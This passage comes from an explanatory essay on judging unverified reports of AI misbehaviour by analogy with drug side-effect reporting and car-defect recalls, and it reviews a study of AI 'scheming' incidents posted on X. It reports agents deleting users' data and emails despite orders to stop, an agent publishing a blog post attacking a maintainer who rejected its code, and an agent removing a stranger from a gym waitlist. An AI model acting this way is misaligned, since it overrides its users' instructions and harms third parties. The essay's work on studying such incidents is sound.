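| 9. Had the user had a similar answer before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
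| 10. Is there a recording, screenshot or transcript of the words? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | 1 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

Several of these answers are debatable. Grok gets 2 points for timing because, in AutoGuide's account, the boy switched to Gork before the remark. Grok had answered his earlier question about sugar normally, but that was not a control test because the question was different. Nasser's video, in which Grok said it had probably asked for "a nude", is not a fair rechallenge because she had asked a leading question. A fair test would have started a new debate about soccer. Even if the video earned 2 points as a positive rechallenge, the total would be 3, which is still "possible".

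Question 5 is hard to answer here too, because one of the children could have said something crude to Grok earlier, or the family could have misheard. There is no evidence of either, so a more generous assessor might answer "don't know" and give Grok 2 points in total.

The Alexa+ report scores higher than the Grok report mostly because only Amazon answered. If an assessor accepts that the Alexa+ exchange happened but accepts none of Amazon's explanation, the answers to questions 2, 5 and 7 become "don't know". That leaves 1 point for the screenshots, the same total as Grok's. This is probably too strict, because the screenshots themselves point to a blocked feature.

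Two people should score a viral report separately before comparing their answers. *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*, a review of a rare cancer in patients taking drugs for Crohn's disease, used this procedure and resolved differences by discussion.

The Grok report could also be "possible" in the WHO-UMC system, but "conditional" seems a better fit while xAI may still have a log of the conversation that could settle the matter. If xAI has deleted the log, the report may be permanently "unassessable".

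### Where the comparison fails

Drug assessors can mostly take the event for granted and concentrate on its cause, because a doctor can usually see a rash and a laboratory can test a kidney stone. A spoken sentence leaves no evidence unless somebody records it. Objective evidence adds only 1 of 13 possible points on Naranjo's scale, which is far too little for a voice product. A sensible rule would cap any report with no record of the words at "possible", whatever its total.

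The scale also doesn't measure a witness's credibility, except indirectly in question 5. Grok's score of one point mostly reflects how little anyone documented, rather than how believable Nasser is.

The closest equivalent to the triamterene stone would be the company's own recording of the assistant saying the words, with the complete context showing that nobody told it to say them. If the context shows that Dana's son told the assistant to play a ghost, the recording is more like the stone with a trace of triamterene, because the assistant said the words but the product may not be to blame.

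A drug's composition is also fixed, so a patient who takes a second tablet from the same batch a month later is taking practically the same thing. In that month, an assistant can get a new model, new hidden instructions and new memories while keeping the same name. A single polite reply therefore doesn't justify deducting a point on question 4. The deduction makes sense only if the assistant has been tried enough times under the same conditions that the behavior should have appeared, and it hasn't.

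In another respect, the investigator of a voice product can be much better off than a doctor. A patient's body changes after the first dose, and a second dose may be dangerous. A company that has stored the context and kept the model can replay the same moment any number of times without exposing anyone to the answer. Suppose the assistant maker replays Dana's goodnight a thousand times and gets "I'll be watching her" about 300 times. When it removes the ghost-story note, the count falls to about one, and when it restores the note, the count returns to about 300. Replacing the note with a harmless one about pasta, as a placebo, brings the count back to about one. Removing the baby-camera notice makes no difference.

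With the company's log and audio, the ghost-story note would score 10 points, which is "definite". An assessor who took question 6 literally would deduct a point instead of adding one, because the sentence did appear once with the placebo, giving a score of 8, or "probable". Since the counts of 300 and 1 are available, it would be better to report them.

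## What can many unverified reports show together?

Suppose nobody can confirm Dana's report, but nine other families post that their assistants promised to watch their children sleep. If each of the ten reports had an even chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were false would be 1 in 1,024. But the nine families may have posted because they saw Dana's clip, and a joke that spreads online can easily produce nine copies. Ten reports are much stronger evidence than one only if the families didn't get the idea from each other.

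### How drug regulators find a signal

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send drug regulators reports of suspected side effects. Regulators receive too many to investigate one by one, so they first look for signals, which are pairs of a drug and an event that appear together in reports more often than expected. The usual method, disproportionality analysis, checks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs.

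The following numbers are invented. A regulator has 100,000 reports, of which 500 are about a new sleeping pill.

| | Hearing loss | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping pill | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 398 | 99,102 | 99,500 |

Hearing loss makes up 20 of the pill's 500 reports, or 4%. For all other drugs, it makes up 398 of 99,500, or 0.4%. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is the first share divided by the second, which is 10. If a and b are the two counts in the pill's row and c and d the two counts below them, the formula is:

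PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

A common rule requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and chance alone gives a value above 4 less than one time in twenty. The sleeping pill's chi-squared value is about 155.

The regulator doesn't have to believe any particular patient. Some of the twenty probably lost their hearing for other reasons, but so did some people who took other drugs, and the comparison roughly accounts for that. A signal is only a reason to investigate further, so assessors would next read the twenty reports individually, using something like Naranjo's scale, and might then commission a proper study.

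The same method could work for voice products if one agency collected complaints about all of them. Suppose 30 of 200 complaints about one assistant mentioned laughter, compared with 50 of 5,000 complaints about the others. The PRR would be 15, and the maker should look for a fault even if every clip was too poor to prove anything.

### Why a high ratio can mislead

The PRR is easy to calculate because it doesn't use the number of people who took the drug, but for the same reason it can't measure risk. If 10,000 people took the sleeping pill, 1 in 500 reported hearing loss. If 10 million took it, 1 in 500,000 did. The PRR is 10 in both cases. The PRR also depends on what else people complain about. If the pill were otherwise so mild that it drew only 100 other complaints, the same 20 reports of hearing loss would give a PRR of about 42.

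Most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. If people reported the same share of reactions for every drug and every event, this wouldn't affect the ratio, because all four counts would shrink by the same factor. But doctors tend to watch new drugs more closely and are more likely to report serious or surprising events. Similarly, users of voice products are much more likely to post a sinister remark than a wrong train time.

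Duplicates can inflate the ratio too, because a patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same case. If the 20 reports came from 8 patients, the PRR would fall from 10 to about 4.

Publicity can have an even larger effect. Suppose a television program links the pill to hearing loss, and 60 more users then report hearing trouble, which in some cases began years ago. The PRR jumps from 10 to 36, though there are no new cases of hearing loss. A regulator can reduce this problem, called stimulated reporting, by using only the reports that arrived before the broadcast. The wave of stories about Alexa's laughter in 2018 may have prompted reports in a similar way. The owner who heard a woman's laugh in the bathroom might never have mentioned it if other people's Echos had not been in the news.

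### A search through three million posts

The closest equivalent for AI is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The researchers searched posts on the social network X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its users or developers. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which may meet only half of the definition, such as an AI system openly ignoring an order to stop.

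| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI, include an image or a link to a shared chat, and contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The search used more than 1,000 keywords, including "gaslight", "without permission" and a skull emoji. The first model was told to keep any borderline post, and the second was told to be conservative. A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot clearly shows the behavior and that scheming is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. It also means that the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, and 29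 scored 7.

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post that attacked him by name. Shambaugh wrote about the incident himself, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which contained no request for anything of the kind, so this case doesn't depend on a stranger's screenshot. The researchers looked into the background of some other incidents, but most of the count depends on what the posts contained.

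They identified four ways in which a post could mislead them, and wrote safeguards into the instructions for the scoring model.

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A fake transcript, such as a doctored screenshot | Reject advertising, scams, memes and jokes, and judge whether the evidence is plausible |
| A false or exaggerated account of a real exchange | Lower the score if the context is unclear, the user may have misunderstood, or the prompt may have caused the behavior |
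| An ordinary error that looks like scheming | When in doubt, treat it as an error and score it below 5 |
| An experiment, not real use | Identify tests so that the researchers can leave them out |

All four safeguards rely on a language model reading the post, without evidence from elsewhere. They should remove many jokes and misunderstandings, but a forger who made a believable screenshot and gave it a serious caption would probably get past them. Plausibility would also have been a poor test for Google's AI Overviews, where the real answers were as absurd as the faked ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some incidents may not be authentic, and suggest contacting the people who posted them when readers need more certainty. They treat links to shared chats as impossible to fake, though a prankster can still stage the conversation behind the link.

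Duplicates were a large problem, with one event accounting for 112 of the 895 posts. In that event, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw to stop deleting her emails, and it kept deleting them. The researchers merged duplicates using software that first grouped posts with similar wording and then combined groups that named the same product and action within 60 days. They inspected groups of three or more posts by hand.

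The hand inspection seems to have introduced a few errors. In one group, the researchers split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. Going by their descriptions, two of the posts are about a deleted company database, two are about a wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several products, so together they seem to cover only two distinct incidents plus the round-up. Counting them as five barely changes a total of 698, but it shows how hard it is to recognize duplicates even when the posts are side by side.

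### Agreement on 52 posts

To test the scoring, the researchers had two experts rate 52 posts. They measured agreement with kappa, the statistic used in Naranjo's study, but chose a version that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Nine language models then rated the same posts three times each, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 agreement with the experts' consensus.

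Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as exceeding the agreement between humans, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging cancels out some of each expert's errors. If those errors were independent, a third expert as good as the first two would be expected to score about 0.76 against their average. The model therefore seems to have been about as good as another expert, which is still useful when there are 183,420 posts to read.

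Like Naranjo's assessors, raters who agree could all be wrong, and a good forgery could deceive both experts and the model.

The test also can't show how many of the 895 high-scoring posts were false alarms. Only about 1 in 205 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so even a very low error rate could account for many of them. If the model gave a score of 5 or more to one in every 500 posts that deserved less, it would produce about 365 false alarms, roughly 40% of the 895. A test of 52 posts would have a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. Someone could estimate the number of false alarms by picking a hundred high-scoring posts at random and asking the people who posted them for the full conversations.

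Experts can disagree much more when they judge harm. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten published incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that readers should be more cautious about trends in "severe" incidents than about trends in the number of incidents.

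### What a fivefold rise means

The study's best-known result is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening, which the researchers use to measure discussion of scheming, grew 1.7-fold. Posts that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Incidents grew by about 47% a month in a statistical model of the daily counts, and by about 27% a month after the researchers adjusted for the volume of both kinds of posts. The rise is much too large to be chance, and more talk about AI doesn't explain all of it.

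It's much harder to say whether the AI systems themselves got worse. The number of incidents in a study like this is roughly the product of how much people use AI systems, how often the systems misbehave per use, and how often somebody notices and posts a screenshot on X. If use of AI agents grew 2.5-fold and users became twice as likely to post, incidents would rise fivefold with no change in how often the agents misbehaved.

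Discussion of scheming is a poor substitute for figures on use. OpenClaw and several new models for agents came out during the five months. An agent that works on someone's files for hours has many more opportunities to delete something than a chatbot that answers one question, so the most useful denominator would be the number of tasks people gave to agents, which only the companies could supply. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider adoption and changes in reporting among the possible causes, and write that estimating how prone models are to scheme would require the total number of interactions.

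Publicity may also have contributed. The story of Yue's emails went viral in the last month of the study. Merging duplicates removes the other 111 posts about her, but not posts from people who shared their own experiences because they had read about hers.

Later figures from the same project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, make a steady worsening look less likely. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by August 9. The daily rate fell from a peak of 10.5 in March to about 5.3 in June, then rose to 11.3 in the 30 days to August 7. The original study ended close to the March peak. If the researchers had compared their first month with June instead, they would have found a 2.6-fold rise, assuming the method stayed the same.

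New releases, changing use and changing attention seem the likelier explanations for much of the fall in reports between March and June and the rise in July. Some newly released models may really have behaved worse, but AI systems in general use probably did not become half as deceptive and then twice as deceptive over those months.

The observatory believes its figures are too low. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that an incident counts only if somebody notices it and posts about it on X, and that software developers posted most of this year's cases. In one of the newspaper's examples, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. Under-reporting very likely outweighs the false alarms, so the true number of incidents is probably well above 1,664. But the monthly counts can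 still give a misleading trend if the share of incidents that people report changes.

The study is more convincing as evidence that certain behaviors happen at all outside laboratories. Six users described Claude deleting data they wanted to keep, in six different settings over about two months. It would be a strange coincidence if all six were lying or mistaken. The reports don't establish whether the deletions were scheming, and the researchers say many of the more serious harms could have come from misunderstood instructions.

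### The comparison with Yellow Card

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Yellow Card, the scheme British patients and doctors use to report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Nobody can guarantee that every Yellow Card report is reliable either, they argue, but the reports are still valuable when analyzed together.

This is correct but incomplete, because the regulator has three advantages over the X study. First, it can ask people who submit a Yellow Card follow-up questions, whereas the researchers removed names and account details from the posts before reading them. Second, it can compare reports with prescription or sales figures, which gives it at least a rough denominator. Third, it receives reports of every kind of side effect and so has all four counts for the two-by-two table. The X study looked for only one family of behaviors, so it has no count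 of ordinary complaints about the same products.

Readers could still compare products within the 698 incidents by checking whether deleted data makes up a larger share of Claude's incidents than of Grok's. It probably does, because many developers let Claude work on their files, while many people use Grok to argue on X. Drug assessors face a similar problem when patients who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than other people, mainly because they already had heart disease.

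### Voice assistants in the X study

This study would have included very few of the voice cases described so far, even if all had fallen within its dates. The search required an image or a chat link, so a post with only a video or a sound recording would not qualify. That excludes the counting noises, Emma's laughter and Husk's runs. Nasser had no record of the original remark, and under the scoring instructions a post without a transcript or screenshot scores 0.

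Hosterman did have screenshots, but she posted them on Facebook. The search might have missed them even if she had posted them on X, because the published list of AI search terms includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok but not Alexa or Siri. It would find a post about an Echo only if the post contained another term from the list, such as "AI". Dana's caption, "My phone threatened my daughter", contains "threatened", which is on the list of scheming words, but none of the AI terms.

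A post that got through the search might still fail at the scoring stage. Under the study's rules, invented running times, miscounted letters, and a camera feature that starts by mistake are all ordinary errors. These exclusions make sense in a study of scheming, but they mean that the lack of voice products in the results isn't evidence that those products behave well. A similar search for voice products would have to collect videos, transcribe them, and keep the audio for cases like the breathing noises.

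### How incident databases admit cases

Two public collections accept a wider range of cases, and neither requires proof that the event happened. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses news coverage and aims to give policymakers an evidence base. Its entries include machine-written explanations of why each event counts as an incident (harm has occurred) or a hazard (harm might occur). The entries carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

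The OECD entry on Grok in the Tesla bases its "incident" label on distress to the children and their mother. It cites the fact that the setting for explicit content was off as a sign that the system had failed. It does not mention that nobody recorded the exchange or that the boy had chosen a crude persona. The summary says that Grok "reportedly" asked for the photos, but the headline omits the word.

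The OECD's entry on Hosterman's Echo, *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage*, also concludes that harm occurred. It attributes the remarks to a "malfunction or misinterpretation", a reasonable guess, and counts a privacy violation as well. Amazon says the camera never turned on, but the entry mentions neither the camera feature nor Amazon's explanation. The monitor gives the Grok and Alexa reports the same label, although they scored 1 and 6 respectively on the illustrative scale adapted from Naranjo.

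The monitor can also count reports about reports as incidents. When newspapers covered the observatory's July figures, the software created an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), and classed the news itself as an incident with "direct and significant" harms. The observatory had stressed that most of its cases caused no significant harm. Anyone who uses the monitor to count incidents would therefore count the observatory's tally of more than 300 incidents as one additional incident.

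The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a case, and editors research events and give each one a number. Its titles are more careful than the monitor's, and most include "reportedly" or "allegedly". It can also be slow. The February story about Yue's emails received an entry only between May and July, and the same batch includes a failed earthquake warning from 2023. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, and they attributed this to its dependence on news stories.

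In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 incidents that the database added in those three months and warns against using clusters among them to measure how often harm occurs. Reports of faked election videos led him to search the Kosovo press and then work backward through earlier coverage, so 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence are about Kosovo. A proportional reporting ratio for Kosovo and political manipulation in this batch would be roughly 10, about the same as for the sleeping pill and hearing loss, but it would mostly reflect one editor's decision about where to look.

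## How do recall investigators handle faults they cannot reproduce?

Car-safety regulators also receive thousands of complaints they can't verify, but unlike people who search X for incidents, they can take the car apart and require the manufacturer to hand over its records. Since the 1980s, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated sudden unintended acceleration, in which a car seems to accelerate by itself and then works normally.

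### From a complaint to a recall

Anyone can complain to NHTSA about a car, whether or not they own it. The table shows how NHTSA handles a suspected fault, as described in its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020).

| Stage | What NHTSA does | What it needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Reads complaints and manufacturers' reports of deaths, injuries and warranty repairs; may interview drivers | Signs of a common fault that is dangerous or frequent enough |
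| Preliminary evaluation | Sends the manufacturer a formal request for technical records and similar complaints | Reason to suspect an unreasonable safety risk |
| Engineering analysis | Tests cars and parts; may ask other manufacturers for comparable data | Sufficient evidence of a safety defect |
| Recall | Asks for a recall; can order one and enforce the order in court | The manufacturer's agreement, or proof |

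During screening, investigators rate a fault by its severity and frequency. A fault that could kill without warning gets at least a middle rating even if it is very rare, while one that could cause only minor injuries never gets more than a middle rating. There is no minimum number of complaints, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*.

Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but conducted only 88 formal investigations. Manufacturers must report a safety defect within five working days of when they knew or should have known about it. Edmunds reports that the government fined Toyota nearly $16.4 million for reporting a defect late.

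A clear mechanism can matter much more than the number of complaints. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes two investigations that led to recalls. One began in 2007 with five complaints about a Lexus in which a loose floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal. The other began in 2008 with one complaint and one company report about a Toyota minivan in which a piece of trim could trap the pedal. Petitioners in 2005, 2006 and 2008 cited far more complaints and blamed Toyota's electronics, but NHTSA denied all three petitions because it found no evidence of an electronic defect.

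### The Audi 5000

The first big dispute was about the Audi 5000. In the 1980s, hundreds of American owners reported that the car had shot forward or backward, often just after they shifted out of park, and many insisted that they had been pressing the brake. In November 1986, the CBS program *60 Minutes* showed an Audi's accelerator pedal moving down by itself. The program didn't tell viewers that an expert had produced the effect by modifying the transmission and feeding in pressure from outside. The footage was genuine but proved very little, as with a clip of a voice assistant whose user told it what to say.

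A federal study, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (1989), concluded instead that where there was no sign of a mechanical fault, the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Good brakes can hold a car even at full throttle, so for a car to race away from a standstill while the driver pressed the brake, the throttle and the brakes would have to fail at the same moment and then both recover without leaving a trace. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake feels a pedal under her foot and a car that won't stop, so she can honestly report that the brakes failed.

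The study did not entirely clear Audi, because the car's idle control could malfunction and cause a brief surge, which might have startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. Audi had meanwhile begun fitting a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake. The lock made pedal mistakes less likely without anyone having to decide who was to blame for each crash.

Critics think the study has had too much influence. The consulting firm Safety Research & Strategies complains in *Texas Attorney Asks NHTSA for Tire Investigation* that manufacturers love the study because it blames drivers for any event that nobody can readily reproduce. This is a little unfair, since the argument about the brakes doesn't depend on reproducing anything. But most cars of the 1980s had a cable between the pedal and the throttle. Once a computer controlled the throttle, a fault could appear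 for a few seconds and leave no damaged part behind.

### What Toyota's recorders showed

Toyota put electronic throttle control in the Camry from the 2002 model year. On August 28, 2009, a Lexus crashed at very high speed near San Diego, killing four people. NHTSA found a floor mat of the wrong size melted onto the accelerator pedal. Another customer had borrowed the same car from the dealer three days earlier and complained that the mat had trapped the pedal. Investigators of a one-time event rarely have both physical evidence and a witness who had the same problem earlier.

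NHTSA counted 3,054 complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas from 2000 to early March 2010. Of these, 71% arrived after October 2009, when Toyota announced a pedal recall covering millions of cars. Many of these later complaints described old events. By the end of 2010, the agency had 75 reports of fatal incidents, but only 21 specifically alleged that the car had accelerated without the driver intending it.

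To get better evidence, NHTSA inspected 58 recent crashes, choosing cars likely to have a usable event data recorder. These recorders store speed, pedal and brake data from the seconds around a crash.

| Result of the inspection | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the pedal | 1 |
| Driver probably pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

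In 29 of the 39 cases attributed to the driver, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more it showed braking only in the last second or so. In the floor-mat case, by contrast, it showed the brake on throughout and a high, steady accelerator reading. This shows that the recorder could document a car that was really out of the driver's control.

The accelerator reading has a weakness, however, because it comes from the same electronic signal that controls the engine. A fault that imitated a pressed pedal would be recorded as a real press. The brake reading comes from the switch for the brake lights. A driver who was braking hard would be wrongly blamed only if that switch or the recording of its signal also failed and the brakes could not hold the car. This combination could conceivably happen once, but it is a poor explanation for 29 crashes.

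The data also depended on Toyota's prototype readers, and some people disputed the results. NHTSA therefore compared the readings with damage at the crash scenes, drove cars with separate instruments on a test track, and read the same recorder with every kit it had. It concluded with high confidence that the pre-crash data were reliable. A company that wants outsiders to trust its conversation logs could let them make similar comparisons.

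### What NASA could not exclude

NHTSA also asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* reports that engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and studied the circuit designs. They also exposed six cars from complainants to strong electromagnetic interference, and none accelerated by itself.

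The engineers found two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code, the car's record of a detected fault. The first required two electrical faults in the pedal sensor, in the right order and within a narrow range of resistances. There was some evidence for this, because one faulty pedal had a short circuit caused by a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal. But if pairs of faults were going undetected, many more should have fallen outside the narrow range and set a code. NHTSA found only 14 codes related to the pedal signals for every 100,000 Camrys.

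This argument from near misses would also apply to voice products. If a memory feature occasionally makes an assistant threaten a child, the company should also find many milder cases in its logs, such as the assistant joking about ghosts at breakfast.

The second possible cause was a software malfunction that opened the throttle without being detected by the car's monitoring system. NASA found no such malfunction, but the near-miss argument is much weaker here because a software failure may not leave any codes. The engineers also could not recover the software's state from before an incident.

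Toyota's road testing was too limited to rule out an electronic fault. NASA estimated that drivers reported unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles, while Toyota reported 35 million miles of testing. Even if every report described a real electronic fault, that much testing would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing one. NASA therefore wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less careful. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

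NASA studied the electronics of the 2005 Camry most closely, but that car's recorder stored nothing from before a crash. The recorder results therefore came from other cars and could not show what drivers had done in the 2005 Camry.

### The software evidence in court

The best-known lawsuit involved a 2005 Camry that sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in 2013, the software expert Michael Barr, who had examined Toyota's code at length, testified for the plaintiffs. He said that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle, and that the safety systems might not detect the failure. He also said that the main processor's memory lacked a form of error correction that NASA had believed was there. In tests on Camrys, engineers had deliberately stopped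 the task and shown that the throttle could stay open.

The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. Barr's evidence gave good reason to doubt LaHood's certainty, but it didn't prove that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car. Barr said such a failure might leave no trace. The jurors only had to decide what was more likely than not, and they could consider other evidence, such as long skid marks that suggested she had been braking.

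Pedal mistakes very probably explain most of the low-speed crashes in parking lots, and trapped pedals explain some of the long high-speed ones. A rare software failure could still have caused a few other crashes. Toyota gave some recalled cars software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together. This software protects drivers from trapped pedals and from many electronic faults, including ones nobody has found.

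### What Tesla's logs showed

A 2019 petition asked NHTSA to recall Teslas for unintended acceleration. The petitioner eventually cited 232 complaints and argued that their number indicated a serious malfunction. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) reports on data from 118 crashes, taken from event data recorders, Tesla's more detailed logs, or both. In 97% of the crashes that involved unintended acceleration, the accelerator was at 85% or more. There was no braking in 90% of them, and in the rest it began less than a second before impact.

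About half the crashes happened during the driver's first six months with the car. That is consistent with drivers mixing up unfamiliar pedals, but because Tesla was selling more cars every year, many of its drivers were new anyway.

One Model 3 owner said that she had stopped and was waiting for her garage door to open when the car suddenly accelerated into the wall. The log showed the car moving at about 5 mph when the accelerator went from 0% to 88% in roughly a second. The car's video showed that it never stopped and that the garage doors stayed closed throughout. She may have misremembered a frightening few seconds, as a parent might misremember a voice assistant's exact words.

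The same crash showed why relying on a single record is risky. The event data recorder missed a late brake press that appeared in the log. In reports from this and several other Model 3 crashes, the recorder's acceleration data also had the wrong sign, so a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing down. Tesla confirmed and corrected a mistake in its reporting software. NHTSA found both problems by comparing several records, though neither changed the explanation of the crash.

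A manufacturer that reads its own recorder can make honest mistakes, and it has a financial interest in blaming the driver. The video was a useful check because its evidence, a closed garage door, didn't depend on a pedal sensor. But Tesla also supplied the video. Ideally, independent investigators would have taken the log and the video from the car themselves.

In another complaint, the owner had parked his Model S, locked it and walked away before it moved, which seemed to rule out driver error. The log showed no power going to the motors. The driveway sloped and had fresh snow on it, so NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid. The car had moved by itself, as the owner said, but its electronics hadn't caused it.

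In 2023, another petition blamed the acceleration on an electrical fault. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again* cites an independent engineer, Jason Hughes, who objected that Tesla's pedal sensors had two isolated power supplies and could not fail in the way the petition described. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency closed the case on December 4, 2026, after almost three and a half years, and found no basis for linking the theory to the reported incidents.

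In March 2026, NHTSA had also denied a petition that blamed the design of the controls, including one-pedal driving, in which lifting the accelerator slows the car. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency found very few relevant incidents. Questioning the design was still sensible, because a design that encourages mistakes can be defective even if the user makes the mistake. Christine Hosterman's complaint about Alexa was also partly about design.

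### The rule on event data recorders

In 2011, the Department of Transportation planned to propose a rule requiring recorders in all passenger vehicles. NHTSA later dropped the proposal because manufacturers were already fitting them to nearly all new cars. Instead, federal rules specify what a recorder must store if a car has one. The basic set includes speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on, all for the five seconds before a crash, as well as seat belt use, air bag deployment and the change in speed during the crash.

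Under the original rule, the recorder takes these pedal and brake readings twice a second. A driver who brakes 0.4 seconds before impact, as the Model 3 owner did, could do so between two readings. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second in later cars.

The rules also require manufacturers to make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so an independent expert can get the data without the company's help. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent, a court order or a specific exception. These rights don't automatically extend to the much larger logs that a company such as Tesla keeps.

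A recorder saves data only if an event is severe enough to trigger it. NHTSA found no data in five of its 58 crashes, probably because the impacts were too gentle. Capturing faults would be harder for a voice product because a threatening sentence involves no impact to trigger a recording. The product would have to keep some data from ordinary conversations in case a user complained later.

### Complaints about other products

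Americans can complain about most household products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) through SaferProducts.gov. A report has to identify the product and manufacturer, describe the harm or risk of harm, give an approximate date, and include contact details, which the public doesn't see. The agency normally sends the report to the company within five business days and publishes it ten business days later. The company can add a comment or argue that something in the report is materially inaccurate. If the agency agrees that it is, it corrects or removes the report.

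The CPSC does not verify each report before publishing it on its site, and it warns readers that it doesn't guarantee the reports' accuracy. The site still has clear advantages over social media, because each report has a date and a source who can be contacted, and the company's answer appears beside it. On a similar site for voice products, readers could have seen xAI's reply, "Legacy media lies", next to Farah Nasser's complaint about Grok, and judged the company accordingly.

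Companies can't wait until they have reproduced a fault or found its cause before reporting a hazard. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If the information is unclear, the company generally has up to ten working days to investigate first.

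Including importers and retailers would help with products like My Baby Bunny, the talking toy whose maker the BBC couldn't find. But these laws are mainly about physical injury, so they might not cover a toy that talks about killing unless somebody could show a risk that a child would get hurt.

### Syringes in Pepsi cans

Official complaint systems can receive many matching false reports. In June 1993, a couple near Tacoma, Washington, reported finding a syringe in a can of Diet Pepsi. A similar report soon came from the same area, and the story became national news. Within about a week, people in more than twenty states had made over fifty reports of syringes and other objects in Pepsi cans.

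The way Pepsi filled its cans made the reports of syringes hard to believe. On the production line, the cans were upside down until just before machines filled and sealed them, which took less than a second. Pepsi released video of this for television. The process made a series of syringes very unlikely, though it didn't prove that nothing could get into a can. The suspect cans also came from different plants and production dates, so one saboteur could not easily have tampered with them all.

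Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration examined cans and questioned the people who had complained. Some admitted making up their stories, and the authorities made arrests in several states. In Colorado, a store's security camera had filmed a customer putting what appeared to be a syringe into an open can. About a week after the first reports, the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, said there was no evidence of nationwide tampering.

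A false report can be an honest mistake. Someone might drop a used needle into an open can, and a relative might later find it and connect it to the news reports.

Not every part of the Pepsi investigation applies to voice products. The affected cans came from many plants, which made a common cause less likely, but a company can change an assistant for millions of people with one update, so a genuine fault could easily produce simultaneous reports from twenty states. Investigators would learn more by checking whether the conversations took place before the first report became public and whether the users had the same version and settings. A log showing that a user had told the assistant what to say would be the equivalent of the security camera footage.

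### Investigating a voice product like a car

The device may help explain a reported answer, even though an investigator can't inspect a spoken sentence for damage. A faulty microphone could explain a misheard question, and the installed app version could show which features were available. Owners should avoid resetting the device, deleting the conversation or updating the app until someone has copied the evidence. In one of the 58 Toyota crashes, the recorder's data didn't match the reported event, and NHTSA believed someone had replaced the original recorder during repairs.

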